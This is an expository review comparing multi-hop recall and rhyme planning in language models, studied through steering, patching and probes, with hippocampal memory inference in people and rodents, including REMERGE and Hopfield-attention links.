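$$y_i = \frac{e^{n_i/\tau}}{C^{1/\tau} + \sum_j e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

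where $n_i$ is the input that the unit receives from the items. The constant $C$ keeps all the pair units quiet when the input resembles nothing in memory. The temperature $\tau$ sets how fierce the competition is.

On the violin question, the model works as follows:

1. The question activates the violin, the hat and the candle. Each of these belongs to one stored pair that could matter: violin–kettle, kettle–hat and boot–candle. The three pairs are equally active, so the model has no reason yet to prefer the hat.
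2. The pairs send activity back to their items. The kettle receives it from two active pairs and the boot from only one, so the kettle becomes the more active of the two, although the question did not mention it.
3. The kettle now serves as a cue in its own right. It adds to the input of violin–kettle and kettle–hat, and these suppress boot–candle.
4. The kettle–hat pair drives the response, and the model chooses the hat over the candle.

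Without the return pass in step 2, the model would be left with a three-way tie. When the temperature is low, the single best match tends to shut out the others, and in simulations of a related task the model recalled its pairs almost perfectly long before it could infer anything from them. Kumaran and McClelland suggest that the prefrontal cortex might adjust this competition to suit the task.

They place the pair units in the dentate gyrus and CA3, and the item units probably in the entorhinal cortex and elsewhere in the cortex. Activity would return along the loop through the deep and upper layers of the entorhinal cortex. Theorists call this big-loop recurrence, to distinguish it from the much smaller loops among the cells of CA3.

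Koster, Chadwick and colleagues (2018), in *Big-Loop Recurrence within the Hippocampal System Supports Integration of Information across Episodes*, looked for this return in people. According to Cell Press, the publisher, 26 young adults learned overlapping pairs of photographs and then had to connect them in a 7-tesla scanner, which produces images fine enough to separate the upper and deep layers of the entorhinal cortex. Koster and colleagues found that retrieved information appeared again in the upper layers, as if it were a new input, and that this depended on how closely activity in the deep and upper layers was linked. People with a stronger link also made better inferences.

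REMERGE predicts this result, and a one-way pass through the hippocampus would not produce it. But fMRI is too slow to show whether the retrieved item came back before the person had settled on an answer, and nobody interrupted the loop to test whether the inference would then fail.

### When the pairs survive and the inference fails

Damage to the hippocampus can impair inference while leaving memory for the pairs intact. In a 1996 experiment that Kumaran and McClelland describe, Michael Bunsey and Howard Eichenbaum trained rats on two sets of odours. In one set, the rats learned to choose odour B after odour A, and odour C after odour B. Rats with hippocampal lesions learned these pairs in about as many trials as healthy rats. When the researchers then presented A and offered C and an odour from the other set, the healthy rats tended to choose C, but the rats with lesions were impaired.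 Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, review similar findings in people with damage to the hippocampus and surrounding tissue, and conclude that memory for the pairs typically survives across tasks and species.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of either account, because in both, the hippocampus stores the pairs. The most likely explanation is that animals can learn a heavily practised pair elsewhere in the brain, in a form that is hard to combine with anything else. The lesions also don't show whether the hippocampus is needed for learning, testing or both, because the damage was present throughout.

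Barron, Reeve and colleagues (2020), in *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*, gave people and mice the same task. First a sound came before a visual cue. Later the visual cue came before an outcome, either a reward (money for people, sugar water for mice) or something neutral. The researchers then played the sound alone and observed whether the person or mouse expected the reward, which would mean linking the sound to the outcome through the visual cue.

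The researchers used light to silence CA1 cells in mice during half of the sounds. On those trials the mice no longer favoured the place where the reward would appear. Silencing the same cells during the visual cue had no such effect, so the mice could still use the direct association between cue and reward. The hippocampus is therefore needed at the moment of inference, even after both pairs have been learned. This doesn't rule out merging, because silencing CA1 would also block retrieval of a merged memory stored in the hippocampus.

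When people and mice inferred correctly, but not when they made mistakes, their hippocampal activity during the sound resembled the activity that the matching visual cue had produced. In mice, cells for the visual cue tended to fire just after cells for the sound, in the order the animals had learned. Barron and colleagues found no sign of the outcome in the hippocampus of either species, but in people they found it in the medial prefrontal cortex and the midbrain. The hippocampus seems to have linked the sound to the visual cue, while other regions linked the cue to the outcome.

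Barron and colleagues take this as evidence against a loop that brings the final answer back into the hippocampus. Their finding may still be compatible with that of Koster and colleagues, who found that an item people had already retrieved returned as an input. That could be true of the bridge even if the final item never reached the hippocampus. The tasks also differed. Barron's participants had practised linking the visual cues to just two outcomes until they made no mistakes, so they may have had little need of the hippocampus for the second step. Also, failing to detect the outcome with fMRI in 22 people is weak evidence that it was absent.

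Koolschijn, Shpektor and colleagues (2021), in *Memory recall involves a transient break in excitatory-inhibitory balance*, used the same task with up to 80 sounds. After the scan, they asked participants which visual cue went with each sound. Participants had inferred the outcome better than chance only for sounds whose visual cue they could name. A person who had stored a direct link from sound to reward would not have needed the visual cue, so this result suggests that most people used the cue to infer the outcome. The hippocampus and visual cortex were also more active on trials where participants both inferred the outcome correctly and remembered which cue went with the sound.

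Mice may also form such a direct link while they rest. Barron and colleagues recorded brief bursts of hippocampal activity in which many cells fire at nearly the same time. Over several days, cells for the sound and cells for the reward increasingly fired in the same bursts, even when the recorded cells for the visual cue stayed silent. The increase occurred only for the set that led to a reward. The connection could therefore form at a third time, between learning and the next test. The researchers recorded the bursts without disrupting them, so we don't know whether the mice relied on this link.

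### The brain can keep both versions

Both accounts could be true. Liu, Johansson and Bramão (2026), in *Episodic events are flexibly encoded in both integrated and separated neural representations*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 36 people as they watched short films made with the video game *The Sims 4*. In an earlier film, character A met character B. In a later film, a new character, C, appeared and then met B. Participants saw each film five times, and the researchers compared brain activity during the later film with activity during the earlier one.

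While C was on screen in a setting, the activity resembled that from the film of A and B, and the resemblance was stronger when the person later connected A with C. When B appeared, the activity became less like that from the earlier film than the researchers would expect by chance, and this difference was greater when people later remembered correctly which characters had met. The same pair of events therefore left signs of both merging and separation, a few seconds apart, and the researchers found no trade-off between the two on individual trials.

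The evidence for merging is less secure. The similarity appeared before B did, but the analysis left out the first viewing, so participants could already have known that B was coming. C may have reminded them of B, and B of A. REMERGE describes this kind of chain, but here it would have happened during learning. Singh and Schapiro likewise point out that in fMRI, activity that spreads briefly from one separate memory to another can look just like a merged memory.

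Singh and Schapiro think the division is partly anatomical. In several studies, CA1 came to represent indirectly linked items as more similar, while the dentate gyrus and CA3 represented them as more distinct. Their model explains this by the two routes into CA1. The long route, through the dentate gyrus and CA3, stores single experiences quickly and keeps them apart. The direct route learns more slowly, and its overlapping activity captures what the experiences share.

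The model also predicts that slow learning with overlapping activity works best when the AB and BC pairs alternate, because a long run of BC pairs would overwrite what the network had learned about AB. A series of behavioural experiments found signs of merged memories only after alternating practice. Singh and Schapiro conclude that the hippocampus probably uses several strategies, including combining memories at recall, and that researchers still have to work out when it uses each one.

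### From lions to stripes

The Dallas question differs from all of these tasks because it draws on general knowledge, or semantic memory. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) describe the standard view that the hippocampus quickly learns the details of single experiences, while the neocortex gradually builds structured knowledge from many of them. People with amnesia after hippocampal damage can usually still name the capitals they learned long before. In semantic dementia, a disease that begins in the front of the temporal lobes, patients lose the meanings of words and objects but often remember recent events fairly well. Someone who has known for years that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the state's capital may therefore be able to combine these facts without relying much on the hippocampus.

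In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026), a simulated neocortex trained on memories from a simulated hippocampus learned the structure those memories shared, and could then work out new spatial and family relationships. This part of the work used no brain recordings, so it shows that such a system is feasible but not whether people's brains work this way when they answer.

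Retrieving a fact also means choosing among the many things a cue brings to mind. "Dallas" may evoke a football team, a television series and an assassination as well as Texas. The left inferior prefrontal cortex helps people choose. In 1997, Sharon Thompson-Schill and colleagues found that this area was more active when people had to pick a verb for a noun with several competing candidates than when the noun had one obvious verb. In 2011, Carin Whitney and colleagues showed that the area plays a causal role by briefly disrupting it with magnetic pulses, which slowed difficult judgements about meaning but not easy ones. Disrupting a region at the back of the left temporal lobe had a similar effect, so the prefrontal cortex is not the only area involved.

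Strokes that damage this control system can leave people with knowledge they cannot use reliably. A patient asked to name a picture of a squirrel may say "nuts". The patient has retrieved something true about squirrels but has not answered the question, much as a person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might say "Texas".

Mediated priming is the closest thing in semantic memory to an unspoken bridge. People read a word aloud slightly faster after a related word, so "tiger" speeds up "stripes". In 1986, David Balota and Robert Lorch found that "lion" also speeds up "stripes", although the two words have little direct connection. They proposed that activity spreads from "lion" to "tiger" and then to "stripes", even though "tiger" never appears.

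The effect is small and depends on the task. Balota and Lorch didn't find it when people had to decide whether a string of letters was a word. Two years later, Timothy McNamara and Jeanette Altarriba did find it in that task, after removing the directly related pairs that might have encouraged people to look for obvious connections. In 1992, Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff offered a different explanation: "lion" and "stripes" may have a weak direct association that is enough to produce a small effect without "tiger" as a link. Faster reading of "stripes" can't settle this, because it measures the response to "stripes" and not whether people retrieved "tiger" first.

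Even if activity does spread from "lion" through "tiger" to "stripes", that would not answer a question. The activity follows connections between words regardless of what the connections mean, so it can reach "stripes" even though lions don't have them. The Dallas question, by contrast, specifies two relations and the order in which to follow them. Something has to select the state that contains the city, and then that state's capital rather than its largest city or its governor. Prefrontal control is the obvious candidate, but the priming experiments did not test it, and most experiments on control asked people to retrieve one fact at a time.

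There is therefore very little direct neural evidence on how people answer two-hop questions about general knowledge. The laboratory tasks show that a bridge can come back to mind during inference, but the pairs are new and usually related only by having appeared together. Research on semantic memory deals with real knowledge, but researchers have seldom looked for the bridge. A direct test would use MEG to record brain activity while people answered many questions like the one about Dallas, and check whether the activity reflected the state before the capital. It would also need control questions that mention the same cities but don't require the state.

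## How alike are two-hop recall in models and memory inference in people?

The table compares the findings on models and people. Every comparison in it is weaker because the models mostly recalled facts learned in training, while the people mostly recalled arbitrary pairs they had just learned.

| | Language models | People and other animals | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active bridge | Readable in the middle layers | Activity for B returns during correct inferences | Good |
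| Causal role | Swapping the bridge changes the answer to fit | Silencing CA1 in mice abolishes the inference | Partial |
| Order of steps | Bridge takes effect before the answer; unclear for long chains | B follows A in mice; too fast for fMRI in people | Weak |
| What survives failure | Single facts, in undamaged models | Well-practised pairs, after hippocampal damage | Mostly superficial |

The easiest similarity to accept is that both models and people activate the bridge, the intermediate item that links the starting point to the answer. Barron and colleagues linked the return of activity for the visual cue, which served as the bridge, to correct inferences, so its recall is unlikely to be a mere by-product.

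The causal evidence is less alike. In models, swapping Texas for California showed that the content of the bridge controls the answer. Silencing CA1 in mice only removed the inference, which could have relied on a merged memory instead. A closer match would be to play the sound while activating the cells for a different visual cue, then see whether the mouse expects that cue's outcome. This may be feasible, since Salehjahromi and colleagues note that researchers can already activate selected groups of learning-related neurons in rodents.

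The mouse recordings show that A comes before B, but they can't show that B comes before C because they contain no sign of the outcome in the hippocampus.

Healthy people are much better than language models at combining facts they can recall. In the first experiment by Banino and colleagues, participants inferred about as accurately as their memory for the pairs allowed. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B could recall both facts behind 1,029 two-hop questions but still got 420 of them (41%) wrong. For four-hop questions, the proportion was 59%. Rats with hippocampal lesions showed a similar failure, since they learned the pairs but were then impaired at the inference. However, the models were intact, so the fair comparison is with healthy people.

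Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, report figures for a similar calculation on a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (trained it further) on invented facts, for instance that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions, such as who created her favourite language, without letting the model write out any steps. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored roughly 64% if it had always combined what it knew, but it scored about 20%. The comparison with people is rough because the people only had to choose between two objects in front of them, whereas the model had to produce a name.

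### Going round again

The most obvious possible cause is the lack of a loop. In REMERGE, a retrieved item returns to the same memory system as a new cue, and Koster and colleagues found signs of this in the entorhinal cortex. This can happen repeatedly. In a simulation described in *Hippocampal Discoveries*, a partial cue brought a memory back to the neocortex, which sent it into the hippocampus again, and the activity kept circulating.

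A transformer uses each layer once per forward pass, so if the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop) forms at layer 20, the model can't use it to look up a second fact stored only in layer 10. Biran and colleagues suspected that this caused the errors they could correct by copying a hidden state from a late layer into an earlier one.

Balesni and colleagues reasoned that if each fact were stored in one random layer, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so a model should answer about half of its two-hop questions. Storing facts in several places would raise that figure. They then invented 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four models on them, including GPT-4o. For 243 of the chains, the training data included only the separate facts. The models recalled these facts perfectly and could generally combine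 them when allowed to write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

Storing the facts in the wrong layers can't fully explain a score that low. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but it still scored close to chance. The staged training also made the model worse at recalling single facts, so the test is imperfect, but it counts against fixed depth as the whole explanation.

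Balesni and colleagues suspect that two-hop recall also depends on how the model represents the bridge entity. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns whom Russ married, but reads "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. A two-hop question needs the output of the first lookup to serve as the input of the second, and the model may represent the two differently. Writing the intermediate step down removes this difficulty, because "Hay" then enters the first layer as an ordinary token on the next pass. A language model therefore does have a loop that can return a retrieved item as input, through the text it writes.

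Looped models, which run the same layers more than once before producing a token, put such a loop inside the model. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looping let small models combine many facts that the ordinary version could not. *DiscoLoop* (2026) adds that the bridge is often readable after the first loop but differs from the vector the next loop would normally take in for that word. When the researchers inserted the normal vector, the model did nearly as well on unfamiliar combinations as on familiar ones, without further training.

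So a useful loop has to return the bridge to the layers that can look it up, in a form those layers can use. If the brain solves the problem the way these models need to, remembering a kettle should produce much the same pattern in the upper layers of the entorhinal cortex as seeing one.

### Can depth stand in for time?

One reply is that a transformer doesn't need a loop, because its layers run one after another and depth can play the role that time plays in a brain. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested part of this idea. They asked 56 people to type the capitals of places where a larger city is a tempting wrong answer, such as Illinois, whose capital is Springfield, not Chicago. They logged every keystroke, including deletions. In 18 language models, they used the logit lens to see which of the two cities was more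 probable at each layer.

In OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, the middle layers favoured the tempting city and the later layers favoured the capital. Across the models and several kinds of task, measures of how a model's preference changed through its layers often improved predictions of how accurate people were and how much trouble they had responding, beyond what the final output could predict. One such measure was the layer from which a model consistently favoured the right answer.

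The result doesn't match layers to moments in a person's thought, and the researchers did not intend it to. Not every model switched from one city to the other. Throughout, the smallest favoured the wrong city and the largest, with 405 billion parameters, favoured the right one. The questions also required only one fact.

Depth can stand in for time when comparing the order of steps or the difficulty of questions, but it doesn't let a model use the same machinery again. Someone with a dictionary can look up a word, then look up another word from its definition. A transformer is more like a row of dictionaries, each with only some of the entries, that must be opened in order and only once. If enough entries are duplicated across the dictionaries, the difference may be barely noticeable on a two-hop question, but it should matter more as the chain of hops gets longer.

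### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

That picture applies only to facts stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A fact in the prompt has its own token positions, which persist through every layer, so attention can return to them. If the prompt contains both sentences about Hay, one layer can fetch "Hay" from the first sentence and a later layer can use it to find "Showing" in the second. Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the two facts among ten unrelated sets, in random order. Without any training on them, the model answered some of the two-hop questions correctly. They suggest that attention makes the task easier because it can reach both facts at once, though they did not trace the mechanism.

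Knowledge in a model's weights is reasonably comparable to semantic memory. Both build up from many examples, and both can be used without any record of when they were learned. A person can know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering a geography lesson. The comparison between the prompt and episodic memory, the memory of particular events, seems weaker.

The second pairing is much looser, because using a prompt is more like consulting notes than remembering an episode. As with an episode, a model can use a prompt after one exposure and find a detail in it from a partial cue. But the prompt normally leaves no trace in the weights, and Salehjahromi and colleagues stress that a model has no lived experience to remember. Models also don't forget as people do. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people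 and nine models. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat lists of 20, and the models were close to perfect on all ten tasks. Asking the models to imitate a person with a limited memory made little consistent difference.

The violin and kettle example therefore has no good counterpart in models. The participant has learned the pairs recently and separately, and can no longer see them. The nearest equivalent in a model is probably a pair of new facts that training has put into the weights from separate documents. People are good at this kind of inference, but Balesni and colleagues found that models performed at chance. The models were from 2024 and the training was artificial, so newer models may do better, but the result is some evidence against the view that the two processes are the same.

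### Attention as a memory

The formal case for a resemblance is much stronger, but it concerns attention. It starts from the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of memory that stores patterns in the connections between its units and can recover a whole pattern from part of it. *A quantitative theory of the functions of the hippocampal CA3 network* treats CA3 as this general kind of memory, in which connections among the cells restore a full event from a fragment.

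Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, devised a version that works with continuous numbers. Its retrieval rule is

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{T}\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the cue and each column of $X$ is a stored pattern. The product $X^{T}\xi$ measures how well the cue matches each pattern. The softmax turns these matches into positive weights that add up to 1, and a larger $\beta$ gives more of the weight to the best match. The result is a weighted mixture of the stored patterns. Transformer attention follows the same rule, with learned matrices that turn its inputs into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$:

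$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of each key, and $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ plays the part of $\beta$.

In an example of the rule, the memory contains three pairs: violin–kettle, kettle–hat and boot–candle. Each pair is a list of five numbers, with a 1 for each object in the pair and a 0 for the others. The cue is the violin alone, and $\beta$ is 2. The cue matches the first pair with a score of 1 and the other two with 0, so the softmax gives weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 (they add up to 1 before rounding). Feeding the result back in as a second cue gives the last row.

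| | Violin | Kettle | Hat | Boot | Candle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one update | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| After two updates | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

One update is enough to recover the kettle from the violin, which is pattern completion, but it doesn't favor the hat over the candle. After the second update, the hat is almost five times as active as the candle. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a single update typically retrieves a pattern that is distinct enough from the rest, which suits a transformer because each layer runs only once. But following a chain from one memory to the next requires a second update. A brain could perform it by going round the loop again. A transformer could use another attention layer, provided that the pairs are in the prompt.

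Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, connect attention with a more detailed model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. It simulates an animal that moves between locations and predicts what it will see next. The model binds a code for each location to a code for the object there, and stores the combination as a memory $p_\tau$. If recall takes only one step and leaves out a nonlinear function, a cue $q$ retrieves

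$$p^{\text{retrieved}} = \sum_{\tau}(q\cdot p_\tau)\,p_\tau$$

Each earlier memory contributes in proportion to its similarity to the cue. This is attention without the softmax.

Whittington and colleagues also adapted a transformer to the animal's task. Its queries and keys came from location codes, its values came from objects, and its attention could reach only earlier steps. A standard transformer receives fixed position codes, but this one computed each new location code from the previous code and the latest movement. After training, some of these codes resembled grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations. They base their argument on the equations, not on this resemblance. The equations link a modified transformer to a simplified version of one theory of the hippocampus, so they do not establish a link between Claude and a brain.

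The sum in the last equation runs over things encountered earlier in the same sequence, which are objects on this walk or, in a language model, words in this prompt. The Dallas question doesn't contain the name of the capital of Texas, so the formal link is more informative about recall from the prompt than about recall from the weights.

However, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, review a proof that an ordinary linear layer trained by gradient descent (small corrections that reduce its errors) can also be written as a memory whose keys are its training inputs and whose values are the corrections made. The same mathematics therefore applies to the weights too. But the result holds for such layers in any neural network, so it is poor evidence of a special similarity between language models and the hippocampus. It also doesn't let a model use a layer twice.

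Gershman and colleagues propose more specifically that, in the brain, the hippocampus stores the keys that locate a memory and the neocortex stores its content. They cite an experiment in which rats received a shock in one enclosure. A day later, the rats froze only there, but after a week they also froze in another enclosure. A brief return to the original enclosure made their fear specific again, unless they had hippocampal lesions. This fits the idea that the lesion removed the means of finding the right memory, though the rats' behaviour alone can't show where its content was stored.

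*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) goes further and likens the whole transformer to the hippocampus in function, though not in anatomy. Whittington and colleagues note that people with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand language, which complicates that view. They suggest that transformers may also model language areas of the cortex, where short-term memory cells would do what the hippocampus does in their model.

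### Shortcuts and merged memories

The direct link from Dallas to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles a merged memory, since both could supply an answer without recalling the bridge as a separate step. Another result from Balesni and colleagues seems to strengthen the comparison. When the two facts about Hay always appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to predict the city directly from Russ.

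But the two kinds of link would form in different ways. Participants in a memory experiment never see the violin and the hat together, but the model was trained on both facts together. When the facts came in separate documents, much as people see the pairs separately, the model showed no sign of having linked them. Its shortcut therefore seems to depend on which facts appear together in its training text, whereas a merged human memory depends on recalling one experience during another.

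Direct links also seem to have different effects in models and people. A direct link should sometimes produce the right answer even when one of the separate facts is missing. Models do this, and Liu and colleagues define a shortcut this way. The people Koolschijn and colleagues tested could not do it when they had forgotten the visual cue. The direct link that may form in resting mice is a better candidate for a shortcut, but the mice had never experienced the sound and the reward together either.

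So far, the likeness is little more than verbal. Both models and people may develop a shortcut that skips the bridge, but the evidence suggests they acquire it in different ways. To compare the shortcuts directly, researchers could weaken the first fact after learning. They could edit a model so that it no longer places Dallas in Texas, and teach people a new partner for the violin until they forget its pairing with the kettle. If the model still answered "Austin" and people still linked the violin to the hat, the two shortcuts would have more in common than they seem to.

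## Do language models choose words before they reach them?

In the Dallas question, a model needs the bridge only until it writes the next token, but a plan for the end of a sentence has to last longer. The model writes one token per forward pass, so a word it chooses early must keep affecting its choices through several passes before it appears. Attention makes this possible, so what the model computes at the end of one line of verse can shape the whole next line. Most tests of whether models plan this way use rhyming couplets, because rhyme restricts the choice of one word and researchers know where that word will come.

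### A rabbit at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph suggested that the model had candidates for the last word before it wrote any of the second line. The word "it" activated features for its rhyme sound, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, the token that ends the first line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing the second line and picking a word that both rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end.

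To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for both candidates and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time, and the last word of the couplet changed only when they intervened at the line break. This is good evidence that the word features there matter. But the researchers changed only features for whole words, so the sound of "it" could still have influenced the second line from its own position.

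The candidates also affected words before the rhyme. In the graph for "like", the rabbit features promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", a line suited to the other candidate.

Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers inserted, not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

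*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds a second example, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap changed the target word and the word before it, but kept the rhyme with "night".

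This result comes from one couplet, and the researchers made the swap at every token position. It shows that a representation of the last word influenced the word before it, but not that the model relied on a choice stored at the line break. In a broader test, the researchers removed the most active J-space contents across a band of layers. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5, but writing a sonnet requires much more than planning rhymes.

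### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. The first is forward planning: given a prompt of $n$ tokens, the model must have a representation of some word or concept $t$ that causes it to write $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$. The second is backward planning: the same representation must also cause the model to write words that lead up to $t$.

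The conditions exclude cases in which a later word is merely predictable. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably read many of the coming numbers from its activity, but the task doesn't require a plan. A model reading "The capital of Texas" might also represent Austin by the word "Texas", and deleting this representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

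### "An" before "accountant"

The shortest plan of this kind extends only to the word after next. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave such prompts to five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When the right article was "a", all five chose it more than 80% of the time. When it was "an", only the largest did as well, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

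The researchers found features for the coming noun that were already active at "is". Setting these features to zero on prompts that the models had answered correctly made the models worse at "an" but hardly affected "a". Multiplying the features by five on prompts that the models had got wrong greatly improved performance on "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. "A" is much more common in English, so a model can usually default to it without any information about the noun, and the plan matters when the correct article is "an".

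Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the accountant features raise the score of "an" directly because the two words so often occur together. They boosted the noun features while freezing all the others, so that only the direct effect remained, and the benefit largely disappeared. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is less plausible for the researchers' other task, in which the verb depends on the number that follows it. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" because the answer is 1.

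In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the end of a question, they steered each model from one answer towards another that takes a different article, using pairs such as "elephant" and "whale". In every model, the choice of article shifted towards the one that fits the new noun. This doesn't contradict the failure of the smallest Qwen models, because Maar and colleagues measured whether the choice of article moved, not whether the model usually got it right. Their prompts also began with two worked examples, one with each article. Hanna and Ameisen themselves found features for the coming noun in some models that performed badly.

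One of Maar and colleagues' smaller experiments helps distinguish a plan from a side effect. They asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of cases and then "1" in 58%, though the right answer is 3. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". The wrong verb alone did not produce the wrong number, so the steering must have changed something about the answer itself. However, this prompt was unusually responsive, and steering changed the number only occasionally across the test questions.

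### Remembering a rhyme and planning one

Over the length of a line of verse, a model has an alternative to planning, which is to look back at the rhyme when it needs one. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the largest Qwen-3 model in Hanna and Ameisen's study wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". They traced how the model arrived at "laid":

1. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan for its ending.
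2. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings the sound "-ayed" into the second.
4. The sound promotes words that rhyme with "stayed", and the model writes "laid".

If the model had planned the word instead, features for "laid" would have been active at the line break, and the choice of "shadows" would have depended on them. The finished couplet could be exactly the same. (A poet who had planned it might have noticed that shadows lay, not laid.)

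Researchers can distinguish the two processes by intervening on the model. Suppose they replace the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that rhymes on "-ight". A model that attends back to "stayed" will still write "laid", but one that relies on a plan at the line break should now end on a word like "night". If the researchers instead leave the line break alone and prevent the second line from attending to "stayed", only the model with the plan should still rhyme.

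A model could also do something in between, attending back to "stayed" from the start of the second line and letting the sound influence every word it chooses. That would be backward planning without a separate plan at the line break. Where a model keeps the rhyme is therefore a different question from how early it starts to use it, and the studies from 2026 have mostly tested one or the other.

### Changing the rhyme at the end of the first line

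Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines on 43 topics. Their largest model rhymed about 60% of the time without any intervention. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and boosted those for a different sound. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the next line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. This meets their definition of forward planning, although the plan is for a sound rather than a particular word.

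To test for backward planning, they checked whether steering had changed the earlier words in a way that made the new rhyme more likely. They took the lines that the models had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and asked the models to finish them while steering towards the new rhyme. If it had, the models should have produced the new rhyme more often from the steered lines. They produced it about as often from the original lines, so although steering had changed the earlier words, the changes did not make the new rhyme noticeably more likely.

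The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific coming word, such as "night", that became active shortly before the word itself. Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the word, and the larger ones sometimes built a phrase around it, such as "in the night". But few continuations contained the word, stayed coherent and also adapted the words around it.

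Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. For each of ten rhymes, they averaged a model's activity at one position, such as the last word of the first line, over 85 lines with that rhyme. The difference between two averages gave a steering vector, for instance

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}})$$

which they added at that position in a new poem. Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as correct rhymes did normally.

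To look for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what remained. Without the first line, the model could no longer attend to the rhyme word, yet every model still produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Subject matter could explain part of this, since a first line about the night may lead to a second line about darkness, and then to "light". But subject matter alone would not explain why, when the researchers had steered a line towards a different rhyme, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original without steering.

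This is better evidence of backward planning than the steering alone, but it doesn't show how early the planning begins. The model could have chosen "light" only halfway through the line and still written "bathed in a golden" to lead up to it.

### A plan that most models do not use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares what researchers can decode at the line break with what models use there. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word, which came on average about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. In couplets, probes at the line break did well in the largest model of each family. Line-break probes beat probes at the first word of the second line by 11 percentage points in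 the smallest Gemma 3 model and by 38 in the largest.

Ma and Rui then patched activations, one position at a time, between prompts that differed in their rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear". In Gemma 3 27B, patching the line break at layer 33 of 62 made 63% of the new lines follow the other rhyme (95% confidence interval 48–78%). In every other model, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. Patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all but the smallest models. The other large models therefore took the rhyme from that earlier word, even though information about the rhyme was readable at the line break.

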